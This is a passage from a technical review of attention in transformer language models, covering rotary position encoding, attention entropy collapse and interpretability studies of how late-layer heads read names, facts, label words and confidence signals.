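Rotary position encoding gives a head a way to produce a large gap without regard to the words. It divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair typically turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token, and the slowest by a tiny fraction of that. When a query at position *i* meets a key at position *j*, a pair with rotation speed ω contributes

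$$r\cos\big(\omega(i-j)-\psi\big)$$

to the dot product, where *r* is the product of the two pairs' lengths and ψ is the angle between them before rotation. The contribution depends on the distance between the tokens and not on their absolute positions.

Suppose a head gives every token nearly the same query and key in the fast pairs, the pairs of dimensions that rotary position embeddings turn most per token. If ψ, the angle between the query and key before rotation, is 0, the contribution peaks at a distance of zero, which makes an identity head. If ψ equals ω, the angle the pair turns per token, the peak moves to a distance of one, which makes a previous-token head. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token, so it loses 46 per cent of its contribution one step away from the peak (the cosine of one radian is 0.54). A pair that turns by a thousandth of a radian per token barely distinguishes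 neighbours.

A head needs several fast pairs to clearly favor one distance, because the cosine of a single pair returns almost to its peak after six tokens. Pairs that turn at slightly different speeds fall out of step at that distance, so their sum has a clearer peak. The head's queries and keys must also be long in those pairs to turn the peak into a large gap between scores.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) finds such heads in Gemma 7B and reports that heavy use of the highest frequencies consistently identifies them. Examples include an identity head in the last layer and a previous-token head in the first. Some of the sharpness in late layers can therefore come from position alone, although we can't estimate how much from one late-layer example.

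### When attention becomes too narrow during training

*Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (Zhai, Likhomanenko et al., 2023) describes entropy collapse, a failure in which attention entropy falls to a pathologically low level while the training loss oscillates or diverges. In a Vision Transformer, which classifies images, doubling the default learning rate drove attention entropy to near zero, and training diverged.

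To test whether sharp attention can cause the instability, they cut the temperature to a tenth partway through training, which made the gaps between attention scores ten times wider. When they did this at epoch 10, while the learning rate was still rising, entropy in the first layer dropped to near zero and training became unstable. At epoch 50, the same change lowered entropy less and the model recovered, but its final accuracy was lower.

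Their theory connects collapse to the size of the weights. The spectral norm of a matrix is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Let σ be the spectral norm of the combined query and key matrix, multiplied by that of the matrix of dot products between the input states. With $s=\sigma\sqrt{n/(n-1)}$, the entropy of every query position satisfies

$$H\ge\ln\big(1+(n-1)e^{-s}\big)+\frac{s\,(n-1)\,e^{-s}}{1+(n-1)\,e^{-s}}$$

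The right-hand side is the entropy of a head in which one token scores *s* higher than *n* − 1 equal others, the case at the start of this section. For 1,000 tokens, where uniform attention has an entropy of 6.91 nats, the bound is 6.40 at σ = 5, 0.48 at σ = 10 and 0.005 at σ = 15. A modest increase in σ can therefore allow a head that could only attend broadly to attend to a single token. Since this is a lower bound, a head with large weights can still have high entropy.

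The remedy of Zhai and colleagues, σReparam, divides each weight matrix *W* by its spectral norm and multiplies it by a learned number γ:

$$\widehat W=\frac{\gamma}{\lVert W\rVert_2}\,W$$

The spectral norm then always equals the size of γ, which changes gradually even when the matrix is large. Without this change, the norm of a large matrix can grow quickly under common optimisers. The model can still represent the same functions. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, seven of eight training configurations diverged with the standard method, while all eight converged with σReparam and reached an average accuracy of 81.4 per cent.

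Hong and Lee (2025), in *Variance Sensitivity Induces Attention Entropy Collapse in Transformers*, put the cause in softmax itself. They prove that if the scores are independent draws from a normal distribution, entropy always falls as the variance of the scores rises. They illustrate this with 200 tokens, for which the maximum is 5.3 nats:

| Standard deviation of the scores | Entropy with softmax (nats) | Effective number of tokens |
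|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 134 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 40 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.012 | 1.0 |

An alternative that replaces the exponential with a simpler function, the ReLU kernel, kept its entropy between 4.9 and 5.0 throughout.

In training runs of a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model with softmax attention, attention entropy gradually fell, gradients grew, and the loss eventually diverged. Hong and Lee attribute the growing gradients to the attention matrix, whose overall size (its Frobenius norm) rises from 1 when attention is uniform to √*n* when each position attends to one token. The ReLU kernel and QK-LayerNorm, which normalises queries and keys before their dot product, kept training stable. Entropy also collapsed in a small model made only of attention layers, so the collapse does not require feed-forward layers.

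The two papers differ on how well σReparam works. Hong and Lee trained small models at many learning rates and measured how far the final loss strayed from its best value, so a lower score means more stable training. Ordinary softmax scored 2.30 and σReparam 2.18, compared with 1.14 for QK-LayerNorm and 1.03 for the ReLU kernel. But they used plain gradient descent, and Zhai and colleagues justify σReparam partly by how fast spectral norms grow under adaptive optimisers. The comparison may therefore understate σReparam's benefit in ordinary training.

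*Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) shows that poorly chosen starting weights can lead either to entropy collapse or to the opposite failure, rank collapse, in which all tokens end up with similar states.

Late narrowing in a finished model differs from entropy collapse, though both require large gaps. Collapse develops over training steps, and researchers recognise it by the unstable loss and gradients that accompany it, whereas late narrowing is a difference between layers of a working model. Neither falling entropy nor a single narrow head, such as the identity head in Gemma 7B, is enough to diagnose collapse. Chen and colleagues also saw entropy fall early in ordinary training.

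### Sharpening in tasks with a known answer

In ordinary text, nobody knows exactly which earlier tokens a prediction should depend on. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) avoid this problem in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* by training small transformers on artificial tasks for which Bayes' rule gives the correct probabilities.

One task uses a random one-to-one mapping between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The model is given some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new input. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, so the model should assign each a probability of a quarter. The entropy of a six-layer, 2.67-million-parameter model's predictions was within 0.003 bits of the correct value on average.

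Agarwal and colleagues report that attention is diffuse in the first layer and concentrates sharply in the last layer on the hypotheses that are still possible. Their evidence is the cosine between queries and keys, so the sharpening comes at least partly from better alignment between the two.

One difficulty with their interpretation is that a head can only attend to tokens in the text, and the outputs that remain possible have not yet appeared there as outputs. A head could attend to a remaining candidate only if the same symbol had occurred as an input. The late heads might instead attend to the used outputs to exclude them, which would also be selective attention but would work differently.

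Removing any one layer of this model, including its feed-forward part, increased the error more than tenfold. The effect of removing a single head varied more. One head in the first layer was uniquely important, while many later heads were partly redundant. A simple probe for the correct entropy improved mostly across the feed-forward layers, so Agarwal and colleagues concluded that attention mainly routes information and the feed-forward layers do most of the calculation.

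A second task tests late attention more directly. A hidden process moves among five states and emits a symbol at each step, and the model must keep updating its estimate of the state. Agarwal and colleagues trained a nine-layer model and a variant without attention in its top two layers on sequences of 20 steps, then tested both on longer sequences.

| Steps | Error of the full model (bits) | Error without attention in the top two layers (bits) |
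|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

At the training length, the variant's error was 21 times larger but still tiny. At 50 steps, its error was higher than that of a network with no attention, which was about 0.4 bits. Late attention was therefore barely needed at the training length but essential for applying the same procedure to longer sequences.

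The variant had no late attention at any point in training, so its result does not predict the effect of removing late attention from a trained language model. It also has two fewer attention layers in total. Comparing it with a variant that lacks attention in two middle layers instead would show whether position near the output matters. Agarwal and colleagues show that attention sharpens with depth on the mapping task and that late attention is needed on the hidden-state task. Because these are different tasks, the results do not show whether late attention was useful because it was sharp.

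### A proof that training can make attention selective

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen et al., 2025) proves that, for one family of tasks, training concentrates attention on exactly the clauses the answer requires. Each problem consists of clauses that link variables by actions, such as *b* = *g*(*a*), and clauses that give values, such as *a* = 3. The model works along the chain one value at a time, and to find *b* it needs only those two clauses.

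Both clauses contain the variable *a*. During training, this repeated match consistently raises the score between them, while irrelevant clauses provide no such signal. If each pair of values has only one action that leads from the first to the second, the share of attention outside the two needed clauses shrinks to at most the order of $D^{-c}$, where *D* is the vocabulary size and *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. After training on chains of one and two steps, the model can then solve chains with up to about $D^{c}$ steps. Experiments with small models show the same concentration.

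Attention becomes less selective when several actions lead to the same value. With five values and all 120 permutations of them, 24 permutations turn one given value into another. A clause with the wrong permutation therefore gives the right answer one time in five, so attending to it does not always increase the loss. Training can converge while a fixed share of attention, under 1 per cent, still falls on clauses the model does not need.

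That share matters in longer problems. If irrelevant clauses hold 1 per cent of the weight and their number grows a hundredfold while the scores stay the same, they hold about half of it. In this harder setting, the proof guarantees success only on chains twice as long as those in training. Huang and colleagues show that the model can go further by training on its own answers to the longer chains and doubling the length each time.

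The proof covers a one-layer transformer with no position encoding, in which the feed-forward part is trained before the attention. It therefore explains how a head can become selective through training, but not why heads near the output of a deep model should become more selective than heads in earlier layers.

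## What information do late heads bring to the final position?

Huang and colleagues proved that training can teach a one-layer transformer to attend to exactly the clauses it needs. In a full language model, researchers have to find out by experiment which tokens matter, usually by blocking access to some tokens or replacing part of the model's internal state. In the handful of tasks they have traced, the final position reads a name, a fact, a class label or a stored estimate of confidence. It reads much of this well before the last layers, and one sharply focused late head lowers the probability of the word it attends to.

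### Cutting attention links

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method called attention knockout. It prevents one position from attending to another in a given layer by setting the score for that pair to minus infinity in every head. Softmax then gives the blocked token a weight of zero and increases the remaining weights so that they still add up to one.

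That growth can affect the result, so a change in the prediction may come partly from the tokens that gain weight. In the earlier five-token example, a narrow head gave "France" a weight of 0.932 and each other token 0.017. If we block "France", the other four weights rise to 0.25 each, and the head writes (0.28, 1.53) instead of (3.75, 0.10). It now writes about 15 times as much from "capital" as before. This side effect is smaller in a head with a strong sink, because the sink takes most of the freed weight.

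Blocking attention in a single layer often has little effect, since the information may already have reached the final position in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues therefore block a window of neighbouring layers, nine in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL and five in the 28-layer GPT-J. Less information then gets through, though some still does. Because they block several layers at once, their results identify a range of layers rather than a single one.

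### Swapping states between prompts

Activation patching replaces part of the model's internal state with the corresponding state from another prompt. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its states, then runs it on the second and overwrites one component's output with the saved version. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that component carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions.

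Since the two prompts have the same grammar and topic, the swap changes little else. This makes patching more precise than setting a component to zero, but it also limits patching to finding components that handle the difference between the prompts. If one prompt asks which country Angela Merkel leads and the other asks the same about Joe Biden, patching can find the components that distinguish the two people but will miss those that establish that the answer should be a country.

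The direction of the swap also matters. Inserting states from a working prompt into a corrupted one tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while inserting corrupted states into the working prompt tests whether it is necessary. Suppose either of two heads can supply a name. Corrupting one has no effect because the other still works, but restoring either one brings the name back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one removes the name, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

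Restoration tests are biased toward late components. In the working run, a component in layer 20 receives correct input from the 19 layers below, so restoring its output can bring back the answer even if those layers did most of the computation. At the final position, restoring the whole state after the last layer always succeeds, because the model's output depends only on that state.

Path patching, a variant of activation patching, changes only what one component passes to another, which helps separate direct from indirect effects. However, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares ways of corrupting the prompt and measuring the result in models with up to 6 billion parameters, and finds that different choices can lead to different interpretations.

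### Copying the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. The average lead was 3.56 logits, and a lead of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

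The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, both numbered from 0, so head 9.6 is in the tenth layer. To find the heads involved, Wang and colleagues patched in states from sentences with three unrelated names and worked backwards from the logits. For the sentence above, the main steps are:

1. At the second "John", two heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Two others, called induction heads, attend to "went", the token after the first "John", and supply a similar signal.
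2. At the final position, "to", heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 attend to the second "John" with an average weight of 0.51. They bring over the position of the first "John" and the name itself.
3. This information enters the queries of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, called name movers, and lowers their attention to both occurrences of "John". They now attend mainly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59.
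4. The name movers copy "Mary" into the residual stream at the final position, which raises its logit.
5. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to the names but lower the logits of those they attend to, which reduces the lead of "Mary".

The prompt has about 14 tokens, so a head that gives 0.59 of its weight to one of them has an effective number of at most 5.6 tokens. The name movers' attention is therefore fairly narrow and selective. To confirm that these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended only to a name. That name was among the five most favoured tokens in over 95 per cent of cases, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

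However, the name movers largely attend to whichever name has not been repeated, which is usually but not always the recipient. If another sentence mentions Mary before John gives the drink, both names occur twice, and the model rates the wrong one as more likely 23 per cent of the time. An extra mention of John does not have this effect.

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the average lead fell by only 5 per cent because eight heads that normally contribute less partly compensated. The researchers suspect that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, encourages such backups.

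*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task and reports an accuracy of only 79.7 per cent for the same model, probably because its scoring is stricter than a comparison between two names.

### Extracting a fact from its subject

The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" does not contain the answer, so the model has to combine the subject with what it learned in training. Geva and colleagues studied about 1,200 such prompts in each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which that model answered correctly.

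Blocking the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking it from attending to the other tokens, such as "is owned by", lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. The final position first receives information about the relation, which specifies the kind of fact required, and then about the subject.

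By that time, the state at the last subject token contains much more information about the subject than its name. Applying the logit lens to "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL gives words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Early feed-forward layers supply most of this information. Cancelling a run of them reduced the share of subject-related words by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30 per cent. This may vary by model family. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers at this position in Qwen-based models.

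Geva and colleagues looked at what each attention layer adds at the final position to see where the answer emerges. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the output of at least one attention layer pointed most strongly to the answer, compared with 31.3 per cent for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the state at the subject, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent word there.

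They then limited what the final position could read:

| Tokens available to the final position | Prompts in which an attention layer extracts the answer (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 68.2 |
| Last subject token and the final token itself | 44.4 |
| All except the subject | 30.2 |
| Only the first token | 0 |

The zero is consistent with the evidence that sinks write almost nothing. The 30.2 per cent is harder to interpret. It may reflect information about the subject that reached other positions in earlier layers, or answers the model can guess from the relation alone.

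In about 30 per cent of the extractions in GPT-2 XL, an attention head's own weights linked the subject to the answer. These heads are mostly in layers 24 to 45 of 48, a range that only partly overlaps with the last 15 per cent of layers.

### Label words as anchors

A few-shot prompt shows the model some solved examples before the case it has to classify. One film review might be followed by the label "Positive" and another by "Negative". In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) examined how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J use such examples to classify sentiment, emotions, questions and news topics.

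They scored the attention links in each layer by multiplying each weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight:

$$I_\ell=\left|\sum_h A_{h,\ell}\odot\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial A_{h,\ell}}\right|$$

Here $A_{h,\ell}$ contains the attention weights of head *h* in layer ℓ, and $\mathcal L$ is the loss. A link scores highly only if it has substantial weight and a small change in that weight would alter the loss. In shallow layers, the strongest links carry information from the example text to its label words. In deep layers, which the paper defines as starting around the midpoint, the strongest links carry information from the label words to the final position.

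Wang and colleagues tested the first step by preventing label words from attending to the text before them. Doing this in the first five layers changed the model's answers considerably, but doing it in the last five made almost no difference. By then, the label words already contain the information the model uses.

The evidence for the second step is mostly correlational. In deep layers, the final position's attention to each label predicted the model's choice. For example, given one case in which the model chose "Positive" and one in which it did not, attention to "Positive" was higher in the first about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The attention may have caused the choice, but heads might also attend to a label that the model already favours.

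Two applications suggest that attention to the labels influences the answer. Raising or lowering this attention by learned factors improved accuracy by 16.7 per cent on average. Replacing the examples with stored states from their label words made the model 1.8 times faster with little loss of accuracy. But neither change applied only to the late layers, so the results do not show how much of the influence arises there.

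### Attending to a word and suppressing it

Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which lowers the logit of "Mary" in the earlier example, does something similar in ordinary web text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the phrase "All's fair in love and". At "and", earlier layers already predict that "love" comes next, because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

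Suppose, with invented numbers, that "love" initially leads "war" by 1 logit and the head lowers the logit for "love" by 2. The odds change from 2.7:1 in favor of "love" to 2.7:1 in favor of "war". If we looked only at the attention weights, we might conclude the model was about to repeat "love".

The head's weight matrices support this explanation. For 95.7 per cent of tokens in the vocabulary, a query that represents the prediction of the token matches that token's own key best. For 84.7 per cent, attending to the token makes it one of the ten that the head suppresses most. These calculations simplify the head's input, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the head on real text. They removed everything it does except copy suppression and found that this preserved 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's output.

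Copy suppression partly explains why disabling the name movers did so little damage. Without them, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker when it reaches the suppressing heads, so those heads suppress it less. This reduced suppression accounts for 39 per cent of the compensation by later heads, and the backup heads account for much of the rest.

Copy suppression also complicates the interpretation of attention to label words. A copy-suppressing head attends most to whichever word the model already predicts, so its attention would correlate with the prediction even though the head makes that word less likely.

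### Reading a result prepared elsewhere

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) traces how Google's Gemma 3 27B reports its confidence in an answer. The prompt contains a question, the model's earlier answer, and a request for a rating. It ends in a colon, after which the model states the rating. At the colon, the model could gather evidence from the question and answer, or it could retrieve an assessment that already exists.

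Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention in windows of 12 layers, using a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked link | Ratings that changed | Most effective windows |
|---|---|---|
| Colon reading the question and answer | About 10%, as in the control | None |
| Colon reading the newline after the answer | About 21% | Centred on layers 30 to 36 |
| Newline reading the answer | About 20% | Centred on layers 22 to 28 |

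Information about confidence therefore moves from the answer to the newline, and about eight layers later from the newline to the colon. The newline receives this information even though the request comes after it and cannot affect its state. In another test, replacing the newline's state with one from a low-confidence case lowered the model's rating, even though the question and answer were unchanged.

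Most ratings did not change when the researchers blocked the colon from reading the newline, so the newline cannot be the only source. With a longer prompt that asked for a category, the same block had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that in this case the signal travels through some of the more than 100 tokens between the newline and the colon. Patching experiments with other prompts and with Qwen 2.5 7B also point to a role for the newline.

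The last layer of Gemma 3 27B is layer 61, so attention at the colon has retrieved the signal by about 60 per cent of the depth. The signal then stays in the residual stream, so late attention does not need to retrieve it again.

A token with little meaning of its own can also hold information relevant to the answer, as the newline does. A count of attention to content words, like that of Wu and colleagues, could therefore miss selective attention to a newline or comma that stores the result of an earlier computation.

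When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the text itself can contain the prepared result. In *Counting on Thinking*, Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) showed models a series of letters and asked which of two target letters appeared more often. Models that answered directly gave disproportionate weight to the last few letters, but when they could reason first, they weighted letters throughout the series nearly equally.

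In four Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 models, however, the final position's attention to the letters hardly changed and stayed concentrated on the first and last letters. In the reasoning traces that Xue and colleagues examined, the models wrote out their letter counts, and the final position attended partly to those counts. An attention map of the final position can therefore show where a result is stored without showing the evidence behind it. The researchers measured attention only in heads they had selected for responding to the letters.

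### Explaining why a head attends where it does

The trace of GPT-2 small shows that its name movers choose "Mary" partly because earlier heads steer them away from "John". Such explanations are rare. In *Progress on Attention*, a 2025 note on preliminary work at Anthropic, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call explaining why heads attend where they do the core remaining problem in understanding attention. In a multiple-choice question, for example, a head may copy the letter of the answer it attends to, but the interesting question is how it selected that answer.

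QK diagonalisation is a proposed method for breaking a head's attention scores into separate matches between query features and key features. For example, one pair might match a surname at the reading position with an earlier mention of it. Adding up the scores from all the pairs and applying softmax should reproduce the head's attention weights, and the active pairs would then explain those weights.

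The simplest version of the method has not reproduced the weights accurately with a reasonably small number of active features. Around 1,000 features contributed nearly all of the result, and they all performed induction, which means finding an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and attending to what followed it. Some matched more than exact words, including syllables within words that start with "C" or "K". Jermyn and colleagues suspect that pairs of single features are too simple, so they are now trying a version with more dimensions.

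They also found that the model spreads many operations over several heads. When they required each feature in their description of an attention layer to use just one head, they typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Listing important heads, such as the three name movers, may therefore be the wrong way to divide up the computation.

### Few components are not few tokens

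In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) counts how many individual feed-forward units and attention channels produce a given prediction. A channel is one number in a head's value vector, and each head of GPT-2 small has 64 of them. His main model, which he trained himself using the GPT-2 small design, has 46,080 units and channels in total.

The number of components needed to account for most of a change in a logit depends heavily on how we treat opposing contributions. Suppose ten components each raise the logit by 1, another 1,000 each raise it by 0.1, and 1,000 more each lower it by 0.1. The small contributions cancel, so the net increase is 10, and nine of the large ones account for 90 per cent of it. But it takes 900 components to reach 90 per cent of all the upward contributions, and 1,800 to reach 90 per cent of the total when we ignore signs.

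In Oskin's main model, the corresponding medians are 53, 11,974 and 23,971. He argues for the smallest figure because the opposing contributions mostly come from the model maintaining its internal state. Two further tests involve removing components at the final position:

- Removing a median of 13 components is enough to change the prediction.
- Keeping a median of 8 components, with everything else at that position set to zero, is enough to reproduce it. Eight random components never succeeded in 115 predictions.

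In 12 models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, the sufficient set contained between 2 and 16 components. The search uses the known answer as a guide, and different starting points often lead to different sets. The sets are sufficient only while the model runs normally at all other positions, so these eight components rely on computation elsewhere in the text.

These small sets do not imply narrow attention, just as having few influential heads does not. Between two thirds and three quarters of their components are feed-forward units, which read no other tokens, and each attention channel can carry an average over many tokens. Narrow attention can also involve many components, since Oskin's method could count a single head that attends only to "Mary" as up to 64.

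Oskin also looked for components that work by suppressing a rival token. He compared places in a text where the last four tokens were the same but the model predicted different words. The losing word usually still received a positive push, but the winner received a larger one. He concludes that there are no circuits for "not this token", which seems to conflict with the role of head 10.7. The two results may be compatible, because his comparison does not isolate cases where the losing word has just appeared in the text. He also removes individual channels, whereas McDougall and colleagues study a whole head.

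### What the traced cases have in common

| Task | Model | What the final position reads | Approximate depth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the recipient | GPT-2 small | The name that occurs once | 83–92 |
| Recalling a fact | GPT-2 XL | The subject's last token | 50–94 |
| Classifying from examples | GPT-2 XL | The label words | 52–100 |
| Suppressing a repeated word | GPT-2 small | A word the model already predicts | 92 |
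| Stating confidence | Gemma 3 27B | The newline after the answer | 50–60 |

In each task, the final position reads something that earlier layers have prepared. Some of this preparation happens at the token being read, as when the model builds up facts about Beats Music or gathers evidence on a label. Some happens at the final position, where the relation "is owned by" must arrive before a head can extract the owner, and the position of "John" must arrive before the name movers can avoid it. Later heads may be able to attend more selectively partly because their queries contain more information about what to look for.

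Attention also brings information to the final position before the last layers. In GPT-2 small, the late layers are the last two of 12. They contain head 10.7 and one of the three name movers, but the other two name movers are in the layer before. In the larger models, the final position can read the relevant tokens anywhere in the upper half of the layers, and in Gemma 3 27B it retrieves the confidence signal near the middle.

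The researchers also chose tasks in which they could identify the relevant tokens. Wang, Variengien and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, and Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. Most of the prompts are short, and the models in which researchers traced heads have at most 6 billion parameters. The results can differ even in a slightly larger model. In GPT-2 medium, a few heads again affect the choice of name directly, but some of them do not attend to either name.

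## Does the prediction depend on attention in the last layers?

In most of the traced tasks, the final position already has much of the information needed for the prediction before the last few layers. If that is typical, removing late attention should change few predictions. Researchers have tested this by corrupting or switching off what the upper layers read, or by leaving fewer tokens in the KV cache for those layers. Models often keep most of their accuracy in both kinds of test, but the losses vary widely between models and tasks, and one model can no longer do simple arithmetic.

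### Four ways to interfere with the upper layers

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) worked mainly with three 32-layer models from 2023: Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi-6B. Without retraining the models, they chose a layer *k*, left the layers below it intact, and changed what the current position could read in the layers above it.

| Intervention | What happens from layer *k* upwards | What an unchanged answer would suggest |
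|---|---|---|
| Freezing | Every layer reads the earlier tokens' states as they were at layer *k* | Earlier tokens need no further processing |
| Noise | Random vectors, or shuffled versions of the real states, replace the states of all earlier tokens | The current position already holds what it needs |
| Swapping | The state of one word comes from a different prompt | The word's content has already moved elsewhere |
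| Skipping | The attention layers do nothing, and only the feed-forward layers run | Attention at this depth adds nothing the answer needs |

Skipping is the most direct test of whether the prediction depends on late attention. Freezing is the mildest test, because the heads still work as usual and the only change is that their input is less processed.

### Capitals, questions and summaries

The simplest task was a set of 194 questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?", each preceded by one solved example. All three models answered about as well as usual when Ben-Artzy and Schwartz froze the upper half of the layers. Accuracy also held up under noise and skipped attention, but only when these started at about layer 20 to 25 or later. In almost all cases there was a critical layer. Interfering at or below it brought accuracy close to chance, while interfering above it did far less damage.

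Swapping shows at which layer the answer stops depending on the state at the country's position. Replacing the state of "Italy" with that of "France" changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" in the lower two thirds of the model, but not in the upper third. By then, the country's identity could be at the final position or at a token in between, such as the question mark, where late heads could still read it. The noise test corrupts every earlier position at once, so it rules out the second possibility, at least for the layers in which noise is harmless.

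The other two tasks were answering 1,000 reading comprehension questions from SQuAD, where each answer is a phrase from a given paragraph, and summarizing 100 news articles. The models differed much more on these tasks.

| Model | SQuAD | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Freezing harmless from layer 18–20, skipping from layer 27 | Freezing harmless in the last 30% of layers, noise and skipping harmful |
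| Yi-6B | Freezing harmless from layer 25, noise and skipping harmful | All harmless in the top layers |
| Mistral 7B | Freezing harmless only in the last two layers, noise and skipping harmful | Freezing slightly harmful, noise and skipping more so |

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that a transformer first gathers information from earlier tokens and then mostly processes it internally. The results for Llama 2 on SQuAD fit this account well, and the model's score rose slightly under some interventions in the late layers. The account fits Mistral poorly. When Mistral has to copy its answer from a paragraph, it apparently continues to draw information from that paragraph until almost the last layer.

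Noise may also lower the score for reasons other than lost information. Shuffling the first token's state moves its massive activations to other coordinates, which changes its key. A head that normally uses this token as a sink could then spread its attention over random vectors and write those into the residual stream. An unchanged score under noise is therefore stronger evidence against dependence than a lower score is for it.

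### Arithmetic without late attention

The three models did very badly at arithmetic, so Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested Llemma-7B, which had additional training on mathematics. They used 110 problems with two numbers, such as "1+2=", and 1,210 with three, all with single-digit answers. Llemma solved about 80 per cent of the two-number problems and 50 per cent of the three-number ones.

Freezing the upper half of the layers again made little difference. Noise was harmless only in the top 10 per cent, or about three layers. Skipping attention reduced accuracy to chance in all cases. (For the problems with two numbers, chance is easy to calculate, because each of the ten digits is the answer to exactly 11 of the 110.)

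Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model uses attention in every layer for arithmetic because every token is critical to the answer. If so, the upper layers have to attend to the numbers, but the freezing result indicates that the states they attend to are ready by layer 16.

The result for noise is harder to reconcile with this explanation. If attention in the last three layers had to fetch digits from earlier positions, random vectors at those positions should harm the prediction as much as skipping attention does. But noise leaves the current position's state intact, so heads can still read it. Skipping attention removes that contribution too, along with the nearly constant vector that sink heads write, and the later layers may rely on both. A less disruptive test would replace each head's output with its average over many prompts, which removes the information specific to the prompt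 and keeps the constant part.

The arithmetic task also used a different model from the other tasks. Running Llemma on the questions about capitals would show whether arithmetic or Llemma itself causes the collapse.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

Other experiments remove a layer's attention and feed-forward parts together. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), the paper behind the four-stage account of the transformer, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones. The models still made 72 to 95 per cent of their original top predictions. Changes to the earliest and final layers did the most damage, while changes to the middle layers did little.

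The last layers therefore matter to the prediction, but this experiment doesn't show whether their attention is responsible. The results of skipping attention in Llama 2 and Yi suggest that, on some tasks, most of the last layers' contribution comes from their feed-forward sublayers.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, examined the newer Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families. Layers in the second half added much less to the residual stream than those in the first half, and skipping a second-half layer had a much smaller effect on later computation and on the prediction. The two studies are compatible if the last few layers contribute more than the rest of the second half.

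Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite earlier experiments in which researchers trained transformers with their attention and feed-forward layers in different orders. Models with more attention in the bottom half and more feed-forward layers at the top tended to do better. A model can therefore perform well with little late attention if it is trained that way from the start, although a standard model may have learned to rely on it.

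### Giving late layers a smaller cache

Llama 2 7B needs over 50 gigabytes to store the KV cache for a text of 100,000 tokens. In *PyramidKV*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose saving memory by storing fewer tokens for the upper layers, on the grounds that attention there falls on only a few tokens.

The paper's evidence for this "pyramidal information funneling" is a set of attention maps from a Llama model given one question about several documents. The maps cover layers 0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, with the weights averaged over the heads in each layer. Attention is almost uniform in layer 0, stays mostly within each document in the middle layers, and concentrates on a few tokens in layers 24 and 30. Maps for Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, also for one question each, show the same pattern.

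Averaging usually makes attention look broader, so if the average is narrow, the heads must mostly attend to the same tokens. We would expect this from attention sinks, but not if each head were retrieving different information. Cai and colleagues identify the few tokens with attention sinks and massive activations, but also describe them as holding the essential information for the answer. The evidence on sinks supports the first description much better than the second. However, not all of these tokens are at the start of the text, and some recur at regular intervals. The maps also stop one layer short of the output.

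The budget rule itself is simple. Suppose the model has *m* layers and may store *K* entries in total, counting one token in one layer as one entry. The top and bottom layers receive

$$k_{\text{top}}=\frac{K}{\beta m},\qquad k_{\text{bottom}}=\frac{2K}{m}-k_{\text{top}}$$

and the budgets of the layers in between fall in equal steps. The constant β, which sets the steepness of the pyramid, is 20 in the main experiments.

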